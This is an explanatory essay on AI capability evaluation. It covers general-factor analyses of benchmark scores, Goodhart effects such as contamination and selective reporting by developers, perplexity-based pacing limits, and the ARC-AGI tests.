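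A test could also predict how well a model will do a job. Suppose a hospital gives 30 models a human reading test and then checks how accurately each one summarises patients' notes. If the models with higher scores write more accurate summaries, the test is a useful guide to how well a similar new model will summarise notes, even if models don't read the way people do. This defence fits the approach of Burnell and colleagues, who want to test what a system does regardless of how it works.

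Decades of research show that an IQ score predicts school grades or job performance in people, but what the same score predicts for a machine has to be checked on machines. That check can fail. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately stable when the researchers varied the items and prompts. But when they compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, the rankings did not support using the tests as predictors. They conclude that such tests need adapting before use on models.

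Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models well. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests from scratch, models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. This stability depends on the models having trained on the same data, but people and language models learn from different data. A model that beats most people on one test may therefore lose to them on another test meant to measure the same ability.

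### Rating what a task demands

Sühr and colleagues call instead for tests designed and validated for AI. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) had already gone some way towards this by measuring the tasks first. A percentage score is little help in predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the next problem might be much easier or harder than average.

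Zhou and colleagues rate each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that makes no demand of that kind, to 5+, which has no upper limit. Each level has a written description and three examples.

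In one story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the rating as what a fully competent solver would need, so it doesn't change when a better model comes out.

People can apply the scales, but Zhou and colleagues had a language model do most of the rating after checking that its ratings agreed well with human ones. The model produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues call this battery of rated questions ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels.

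To measure a model, researchers give it the battery and plot how often it succeeds at each level of each demand. Its ability on each scale is the level at which its success rate drops off. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. Comparing abilities with demands also explains the failure and suggests what the model's developers would have to improve.

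The scale for the amount of material accounts for a common way of making tests look harder, which is to add more material. A model is more likely to make a mistake in ten simple sums than in one, even though the arithmetic is no harder. This may be part of why large versions of the shift-scheduling test in the Kaggle competition were hard. Zhou and colleagues also rate how easily a solver could guess the answer, so that a multiple-choice question isn't mistaken for an easy problem.

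In tests of the method on 15 language models, bigger models did better mainly on knowledge, while models that write out their reasoning did better on logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other people. Many benchmarks turned out to measure something other than what their designers intended, or lacked questions at some levels of difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on the ratings and a model's past results. It predicted success on individual questions better than rival programs that worked from the text of the question. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were new to the programs, where developers most need predictions. The ratings would have been useless as predictors if models had failed easy questions as often as hard ones.

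The scales still draw on human psychology. Zhou and colleagues adapted their list of abilities from research on people, animals and AI, and their idea of a demanding task may not match what is hard for a machine. ADeLe contains only text, so it would not show that a model that reasons well in conversation misreads a clock face. The 15 models are also old by now, and good predictions for them don't guarantee good predictions for systems built differently.

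Zhou and colleagues left out human abilities they thought uninformative about AI, such as working memory and processing speed. Those two abilities account for 20 of the 100 points on the AGI Score.

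## Whether AI models have a general factor

Psychologists can add up a person's subtest scores because human abilities are correlated. The abilities of AI models may not necessarily be, but researchers can check using existing scores for thousands of models on dozens of benchmarks.

Gignac and Szodorai define AGI as what different tasks have in common when models' performance on them rises and falls together. A group of quite weak models could meet this definition. Most people use the term AGI for a level of ability, and correlations between scores cannot show whether any model has reached that level.

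### From a table of scores to one factor

The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher rescales every column to the same mean and spread, then correlates each pair of columns. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which is the first component. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. A component's eigenvalue measures how much variation it captures. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, so a component with an eigenvalue of 1 captures as much variation as a single benchmark.

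Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions). The eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. (They should add up to 5, not 5.03, but the slip is too small to matter.) The first component therefore accounts for 4.50/5, or 90%, of the variation. Another way to summarise the eigenvalues is the effective dimensionality:

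$$d = \frac{\left(\sum \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum \lambda_k^2} = \frac{5^2}{4.50^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 1.23$$

This would be 1 if a single component captured everything and 5 if all five were equally large. The value is 1.23, so the five benchmarks behave almost like one test.

Even unrelated scores have a first component, so a researcher needs to know how large it would be by chance. Parallel analysis estimates this by shuffling each column thousands of times, so that the scores in a row no longer belong to the same model, and recalculating the eigenvalues each time. A component counts as real only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. For Krakauer's table, the first component's eigenvalue was well above its threshold of 2.06, which is already 41% of the variation. The second component's eigenvalue was 0.35, below its threshold of 1.48.

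The first component can also explain a high percentage of the variance because the tests are all alike. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a first component that explains 95% of the variance in ten models' scores on cybersecurity tasks alone, which are not a broad test of intelligence.

### The first large study

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023; final version 2024) analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard, after removing near-duplicates from an initial 3,862. The average correlation between scores on 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation.

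The correlations may be higher than in people partly because the tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, so chance errors mostly cancelled out. For the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. All the tests also used text, and none involved spatial puzzles.

Ilić and Gignac chose tests to represent four of the broad abilities in CHC theory: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. When they fitted a model with those four abilities under a general factor, it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Apart from the general factor, they found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading. This weakens the case for profiling machines by human categories. But knowledge and reading are hard to separate in people too, and Ilić and Gignac admit that their reasoning tests were not very good.

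Ilić and Gignac left open whether language models show intelligence or achievement, although Krakauer writes that they concluded it was achievement. The earlier paper by Gignac and Szodorai favoured achievement. The correlations between test scores can't settle the question because preparation can also produce them, as when students who revise hard for every exam do well in every subject.

### The rise and fall of the factor

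Krakauer's full table covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. More than half of it is empty because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on the new ones, so each analysis uses only models with a complete set of scores.

The first component's 90% share is partly an effect of time, because newer models tend to score higher across the benchmarks. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children because both grow with age. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, then analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Models that scored above the line on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

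Krakauer also analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks (the five above without GPQA Diamond):

| Models released | Number of models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's view, the factor was strongest when every company was building larger versions of the same kind of model. It then weakened as companies specialised, especially once they released reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. With all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, which had seven models each.

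The 64% figure comes from only four models, too few for parallel analysis. With eight models, the first component of shuffled scores explained 61% or more of the variance one time in twenty, and chance has a larger effect with four. Krakauer calls the sign of a second factor in this period suggestive, but the second component failed parallel analysis whenever there were enough models to run it.

The fall may also have occurred because the best models were close to full marks on several of these benchmarks by late 2024, so their scores differed less. Suppose each score is a model's general ability plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, any two benchmarks will correlate at 100/109, or 0.92, and the first of four components will account for 94% of the variation. If the standard deviation of ability shrinks to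 3 points, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the share to about 63%. A fall very close to the one Krakauer found can therefore occur without any model specialising.

Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs has a similar problem. After removing the first component from the five-benchmark scores, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But after each model's overall level is subtracted, a model that is above its own level on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the remaining correlations will average about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond at 0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests that hard reasoning and routine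 step-by-step work are partly separate.

### Analyses of newer models

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a leaderboard from July 2026 on which one organisation had tested all the models in the same way. The main analysis covers 12 text benchmarks and 96 entries (a model can appear more than once, at different reasoning settings). Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variation. Zhu used different benchmarks and a wider range of models than Krakauer did for late 2024, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Zhu's results show no sign that the general factor is disappearing.

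Release date accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's general factor. Adjusting for it lowered the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. Krakauer's figure is a different measure.

As a more practical test, Zhu then hid one benchmark and predicted its scores from the other 11. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks that require using tools, a simple average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in scores, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The extra factors improved predictions only with linear methods, which were the most accurate, and worsened them with methods based on decision trees. Parallel analysis indicated only one factor in the data, so a second or third dimension can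 evidently be too weak to pass that test and still improve a prediction slightly.

The best-known single-number measure of AI models' general capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It places each model on one scale and fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, showing the expected score at each position on the scale. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it added seven in the middle of the year.

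The method assumes that one number per model is enough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes it, acknowledges that real capabilities probably depend on a range of skills. The fact that the index exists is therefore not evidence for a general factor, but the close fit between its predictions and models' actual scores is some evidence. Epoch AI also found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises these correlations.

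In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for only about half the variation. The benchmarks were much more varied than Krakauer's and included computer games, video and operating a desktop computer. Many models had not taken many of the tests, so the analyst filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models. A second component was borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working independently on computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague who saw the list of benchmarks recognised the pattern as Anthropic's Claude, and the five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude.

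Tests borrowed from psychology give mixed evidence of a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. The researchers then gave ten models Raven's puzzles, a test of spatial working memory and the card-sorting test described earlier. Models' average scores on these three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. But Raven's puzzles in picture form, which are among the best indicators of *g* in people, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Because this figure comes from ten models at most, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. If a larger sample confirms the low figure, standard benchmarks will be a poor guide to how well a model reasons about pictures.

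### Why scores rise together

Almost all these models are transformers trained on much the same internet text. These similarities can't by themselves explain why some models do better than others on everything. They could only explain why many abilities improve together when something else improves, which might be computing power, the quality of the training data, or the effort developers put into raising scores.

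Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values it learns in training), with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects model size. According to Zhu, when Kearns adjusted one set of scores for size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains only part of the factor.

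Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed the answers of more than 4,000 open models to six benchmarks. They separated a general factor from the specific skill that each benchmark measures. The general factor rose steadily with model size, but most of the specific skills hardly did. A model's submitter accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, presumably because different teams use different data and training methods. Its architecture accounted for 4%.

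Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. The difference matters to forecasters because in the contingent world, models won't progress on a new task until someone funds the work.

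The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer work, but this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues also found that models set up to follow instructions did better on the skill specific to following instructions but worse on the skill specific to MuSR, a reasoning test. Both findings come from observing finished models, which differ in many other ways.

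Leaderboards can't separate these causes, because newer models usually have more computing power, better data and more targeted training all at once. Somebody would have to vary one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Train models of several sizes with the same data and method | Scores on unrelated tests rise together with size |
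| Shared data | Remove one subject, such as programming, from the training data | Scores in other subjects fall too |
| Common architecture | Train two architectures on the same data with the same computing power | Abilities improve together in one architecture but not in the other |
| Work on every known benchmark | Give the models a private test of an unusual skill | Scores on it correlate weakly with the general factor |

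Epoch AI proposes the last of these experiments but notes that outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for a model. A weak correlation could also have a simpler cause. For example, a model that reasons well could score badly on Raven's puzzles because it misreads the images.

### One number or a profile

For text tasks, a single number is a reasonable way to rank models released over several years, and it predicts scores on a similar new benchmark fairly well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a program that fills gaps in a table of scores using each model's overall level, each benchmark's difficulty and just two further dimensions. Such shortcuts are riskier for the most advanced models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* compared 11 ways of estimating a benchmark score from a fraction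 of the questions, and all became much less accurate for models stronger than those used to calibrate them.

A single number is also less useful for choosing between the best current models, which is what many people want from a leaderboard. When Hardy, Reuel and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the published average, the two rankings correlated at 0.86, but only one model from the top 1% of the old ranking stayed in the top 1% of the new one. A buyer comparing two models released in the same month would learn more from their separate scores on the relevant tasks.

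That is a good argument for publishing a profile, but it doesn't show that the profile should have ten abilities, or which ones. Researchers have found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), whose lead author later led DeepMind's framework, found three, for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. *From Benchmarks to Skills*, by Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, applied factor analysis to 60 models and 44 benchmarks and, by Zhu's account, found eight. Zhu attributes the disagreement partly to the different rules researchers use to decide how many factors to keep. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because an analysis can reveal only the dimensions they test, as *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out. Until researchers agree on the structure, each score in a profile is best read as a model's result on a group of tasks, not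 as a measurement of a separate ability.

None of this supports expressing progress towards AGI as a percentage. Only two models have AGI Scores, so every correlation is either perfect or impossible to calculate, and nobody can check whether the ten abilities form a general factor. Scoring more models would not help with long-term memory storage if they all scored zero, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, because researchers would have to leave out an ability whose scores don't vary. One factor could then account for 99% of the differences between models even though none of them could remember the previous day.

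## How optimising for a test score breaks its meaning

The correlations between AI models' scores come from models whose developers were trying to raise those scores. Krakauer points out that AI companies optimise for known benchmarks, while the designers of new benchmarks know what existing models can do. Psychologists' tests of people have no such feedback loop. Most people do little to prepare for an IQ test, but a company can spend months training a model with particular tests in mind and then advertise the results.

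### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had tracked incomes most reliably. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and incomes had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals could explain part of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it to control something.

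In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern restated it in its best-known form in 1997 as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart explains that people change their behaviour to meet a target, and that the authorities who set it may ignore manipulation because they also want to show they have met it. A company that tests its own models and publishes the results has the same incentive to ignore manipulation.

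The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law in the 1970s: the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort whatever it is supposed to monitor (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Campbell's law covers damage to the work being measured as well as to the measure. In a school experiment in Texarkana, for example, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to how much each child's test score rose. They taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator discovered this, the contractors argued that raising scores on that test was the agreed goal.

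### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways a measure can diverge from its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. For a cognitive battery, the measure is the score and the goal is the ability being tested.

Regressional Goodhart comes from chance. Every score includes some luck, so the system with the highest score has probably been lucky as well as able. Suppose an examiner tests 100 systems, and each score is the system's ability plus a random error. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean:

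$$\text{expected best score} = 2.51 \times \sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.5$$

Ability accounts for half the variance in the scores, so the winner's expected ability is half its score, or about 1.8. The ablest of the 100 systems would have an ability of about 2.5. A more reliable test reduces the problem:

| Reliability of the test | Expected best score | Winner's expected ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
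| 0.80 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to correct. In this example, the examiner can correct for it by multiplying each score by the test's reliability. The highest scorer is still the best choice, though it is not as good as its score suggests.

The correction depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very high abilities, higher scores go with lower ability among the top scorers. Cheating can have a similar effect. Suppose ten out of 1,000 systems have seen the answers, which adds six standard deviations to their scores, and the test is otherwise perfect. Those ten will almost certainly take the top ten places, although their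 ability is only about average, while the next ten will be about 2.7 standard deviations above average.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when scores go beyond the range in which researchers observed the original relationship. People who can repeat more digits tend to do better on other cognitive tests. A language model that repeats 1,000 digits is far outside the human range, and it uses a different process, with the digits still in its input. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate, because a system's behaviour can change sharply as it scales up. An instrument can also fail at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

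Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody raises a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. People with large vocabularies have usually read a lot and worked out what many words mean from context, so a vocabulary test is evidence of more than vocabulary. Drilling a child in the 40 words on the test raises the child's score without making the child a better reader. Manheim and Garrabrant also consider a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests may both rise, but the correlation between them will probably fall, because pupils now differ less in a skill that affected both. The same could happen if every AI company trained its models to handle multiple-choice questions. The training might well improve the models, but their scores on one test would then predict their scores on another less accurately.

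Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone whose aims differ from the measurer's exploits the measure. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Similarly, an AI company that wanted a government contract could add a component to its system that did nothing except pass one subtest.

A company can exploit a test without changing any model, by choosing which models to submit. Suppose a regulator's score reflects a model's quality plus how well it suits the test's format. A company that cares mostly about running costs could submit only models that are cheap to run and suit the format. The top scorers the regulator approves would then be cheap models, even if cost and score were unrelated among all the models the company built.

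*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about regressional effects, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. The first objection is fair, since luck inflates the top score even when nobody has prepared for the test. But it is still useful for an examiner to distinguish regressional effects from other kinds, because adding questions reduces the effect of luck but not that of leaked answers.

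### Raising a score without the ability

The most direct way to optimise for a test score is to train on the test items. Contamination means that the items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because companies train models on text from the web, where people post test questions. Suppose a history test samples 50 facts from 1,000 that an educated adult might know, and a model knows 60% of the 1,000. If the model then memorises the 50 answers, its score rises from about 60% to 100%, but it still knows only 62% of the 1,000 facts.

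Comparing public and private tests can reveal contamination. Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI gives models a puzzle test that Mensa Norway publishes online and another that has never been on the public internet. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored an IQ of 136 on the public test and 116 on the private one, at about the 99th and 86th percentiles of people. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could a harder private test or different norms. Separating these explanations would require giving both tests to the same sample of people.

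SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, had been one of the main tests of AI programming. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value because models had been trained on some of the problems, and many of the automatic checks it audited rejected correct solutions. These faults are worse together. Suppose the checks for 10% of the problems reject correct solutions. A perfect programmer who had never seen the problems would score about 90%, and a model could score much higher only if it had learned in training what the faulty checks accept. Close to 100%, a higher score would then be evidence of exposure to the problems more than of skill.

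A developer can also train a model on the type of item without seeing the test's actual items. Designers of matrix puzzles tend to reuse certain rules, such as rotating a shape or adding one more of it in each row. A program can apply these rules to generate millions of practice puzzles, so keeping the real ones private gives only partial protection. According to Hackett's *The biggest mistake in AI research*, the winning team in the 2025 ARC Prize competition succeeded mainly by generating more and better practice puzzles. Schools do the equivalent when they coach pupils with similar questions from other tests. In the 1970s educators still disagreed about whether that was acceptable, although most thought the Texarkana contractors' conduct scandalous.

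*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), gives evidence from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Training on even a limited amount of extra data from the site raised a model's performance on similar questions by up to 112% in relative terms. Some of that gain may be a real improvement in answering the kind of question people ask there, but anyone who reads the ranking as a measure of general ability would overestimate how much the model had improved.

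A developer can add a separate component for a single subtest. For example, a short program could handle the card-sorting test described earlier by using one rule until it made a mistake, then trying the other two. It would make at most two errors in finding the first rule and two after each change, or 12 over the usual six rounds. A model that handed the task to this program would earn the AGI Score's point for adaptation, even though the program could not adapt to anything except changes in the card-sorting rule.

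Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result also raises the score. Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions have equal ability and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will on average be about 6 points too high. In practice versions differ in ability, so some of the best version's lead may reflect greater ability. A reader can't tell how much without knowing how many versions the company tried and how they scored.

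A company can report results selectively without running any extra tests. GPT-5's AGI Score is 57%, but it averages 84% on its five best abilities, and a company could publish only those five results without stating a false number. Gaps like those in Krakauer's table are common even when no one intends to mislead.

### What practice does to people's scores

People also get higher scores when they retake an intelligence test. If practice raised general intelligence, *g*, the gains should be largest on the subtests that depend most on it. In Spearman's model, skills specific to one subtest matter more when its loading on *g* is low. This is how far three subtests would rise, in standard deviations, if practice improved either *g* or all the specific skills by half a standard deviation:

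| Loading on *g* | Gain if *g* improves | Gain if specific skills improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The gains correlate with the loadings at +1 in the middle column and at about −0.99 in the right-hand column.

*Score gains on g-loaded tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) combined 64 studies in which a total of 26,990 people took a test battery more than once. After corrections for statistical error, the correlation between a test's g loading (how strongly its scores reflect general intelligence) and the gain in its scores was −1.00. People seem to have got better at the particular tests without becoming more intelligent.

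The corrections can make the pattern look neater than it is, and a negative correlation doesn't rule out a small rise in *g* masked by a larger rise in specific skills. Retaking a test is also a much weaker intervention than training, which can change almost everything a model can do. An analyst could still run the same check on AI. If a new model gained most on the tests that correlate least with the rest, targeted preparation would be a more likely explanation than a general improvement.

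### When a low score is an advantage

If a high score triggers restrictions, companies have a reason to score low. Some American schools in the 1970s were similarly rumoured to give the first of two tests in a way that kept scores down, so that pupils would seem to improve more by the second.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using a measure of AI capability to limit AI development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other training methods mainly put it to use. Companies could therefore track progress by measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its loss *L* is an average over *N* tokens:

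$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^L$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further major capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He wants companies to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to go past a limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring what AI systems do.

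OpenAI had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, when it had little reason to distort the result. A limit would change that. The first problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently, as David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out. Manheim, who co-wrote the paper on Goodhart's law, says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token is then easier to predict, so the loss per token is lower. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well:

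| Invented numbers | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| Total loss | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |

With a limit of 0.70, Company B would have to stop and Company A could continue. Company B could get back above the limit by training its next model with longer tokens, without making it worse at prediction. Companies could prevent this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to measure the loss on the same text. Each company now uses its own private code, and some code is easier to predict.

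Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to teach the model to do things such as write code and solve science problems. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

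A company could therefore stop pretraining just short of the limit and put its computing power into reinforcement learning. Its loss would stay the same while its models became more capable. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic has an interest in the argument, since its own models would look closer to a limit on loss per token than OpenAI's. But the example of GPT-4o and o1 doesn't depend on how Anthropic divides text into tokens. Pachocki's proposal does allow other measurements alongside perplexity.

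A limit based on a cognitive battery would create similar incentives. Suppose a law applied to every system with an AGI Score of 95% or more. A company could keep its model below that threshold by selling long-term memory separately. The model could score at most 90% without the memory, but customers could add it after buying the model.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, discuss the same difficulty for rules that limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to avoid it, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. By the same principle, a battery would count the memory product as part of the model. That would sometimes overstate what a customer uses, but the company would gain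 nothing by splitting up its product.

### When training for the test is progress

Developers can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that no system could pass a broad enough battery without acquiring the abilities it is meant to measure, so training for the battery is progress. Khoja and Hiscott's use of the AGI Score as a list of engineering problems depends on this view. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their definition is more robust than a fixed dataset because it specifies tasks that graders can test in many ways. Graders can therefore write new questions whose answers developers cannot have memorised.

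The reply is convincing for memory storage. A model that can remember any group of made-up people two days later, along with new stories, corrections and procedures, has a useful long-term memory, even if its developers built it with the test in mind. The tasks are samples of the ability itself, and a grader can invent far more of them than anyone could prepare for. Much the same is true of speech recognition, since a system that correctly transcribes any recording can recognise speech.

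Hackett distinguishes a target, the property someone cares about, from a probe, an indirect measure that correlates with it. Few people need to solve matrix puzzles in daily life, but psychologists use them because scores correlate with other abilities. That correlation was found in people who had not trained for years on matrices. A developer who trains a model on millions of them has raised its score on the probe but may not have improved the target at all.

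Chess is an older example. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They expected a machine to need something like human thought to play well. Engineers instead built programs that play better than any human and can do nothing else. Hackett concludes that a developer who can concentrate on one known task will find shortcuts that a person, who has to use general abilities, cannot take.

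Shortcuts take more work on a broader battery, but only a very broad one makes them useless. Suppose a team needs one month to build a specialised component for one kind of task, and 100 months to make a general improvement that would cover every kind. For a battery with ten kinds of task, the specialised components take ten months. They are slower than the general improvement only when there are more than 100 kinds. The AGI Score lists 47 narrower abilities, several of which need more than one kind of task, and a large company could assign a team to each. A system built that way might score very well. Whether it could do a job that is not on the list would depend on how much the components had in common, which could not be determined from its score.

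Training for many tasks at once can also produce abilities that nobody trained for directly. In Epoch AI's "deep" world, practice on a broad battery should improve performance outside it, but in the "contingent" world, where abilities are separate, the gains will stay close to the tasks that developers worked on. Testing a model on tasks unknown to its developers, both before and after training, shows how far the gains extend. Suppose its score on the battery rises from 60% to 90%. If its score on the unknown tasks rises from 60% to 85%, most of the gain is real, but if that score rises only from 60% to 63%, the model has mostly learned to do the battery's own tasks.

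## The ARC-AGI tests: an attempt to measure learning that training cannot buy

The ARC-AGI tests give AI systems puzzles and games that the systems' developers have not seen, each with a different rule to work out. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, now runs the series. Language models initially scored close to zero on each of the three versions. By November 2026 the best models had scored above 95% on all three.

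### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objected to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks, such as board games. Developers can make a system almost arbitrarily good at a known task by giving it enough training data or building in knowledge of the task, yet the system may still be very bad at anything new. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

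Suppose two programs play a card game equally well, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50 million. They would get the same score on a test of skill. By Chollet's definition, the program that needed 50 games is far more intelligent, unless its programmers had written a good strategy into it.

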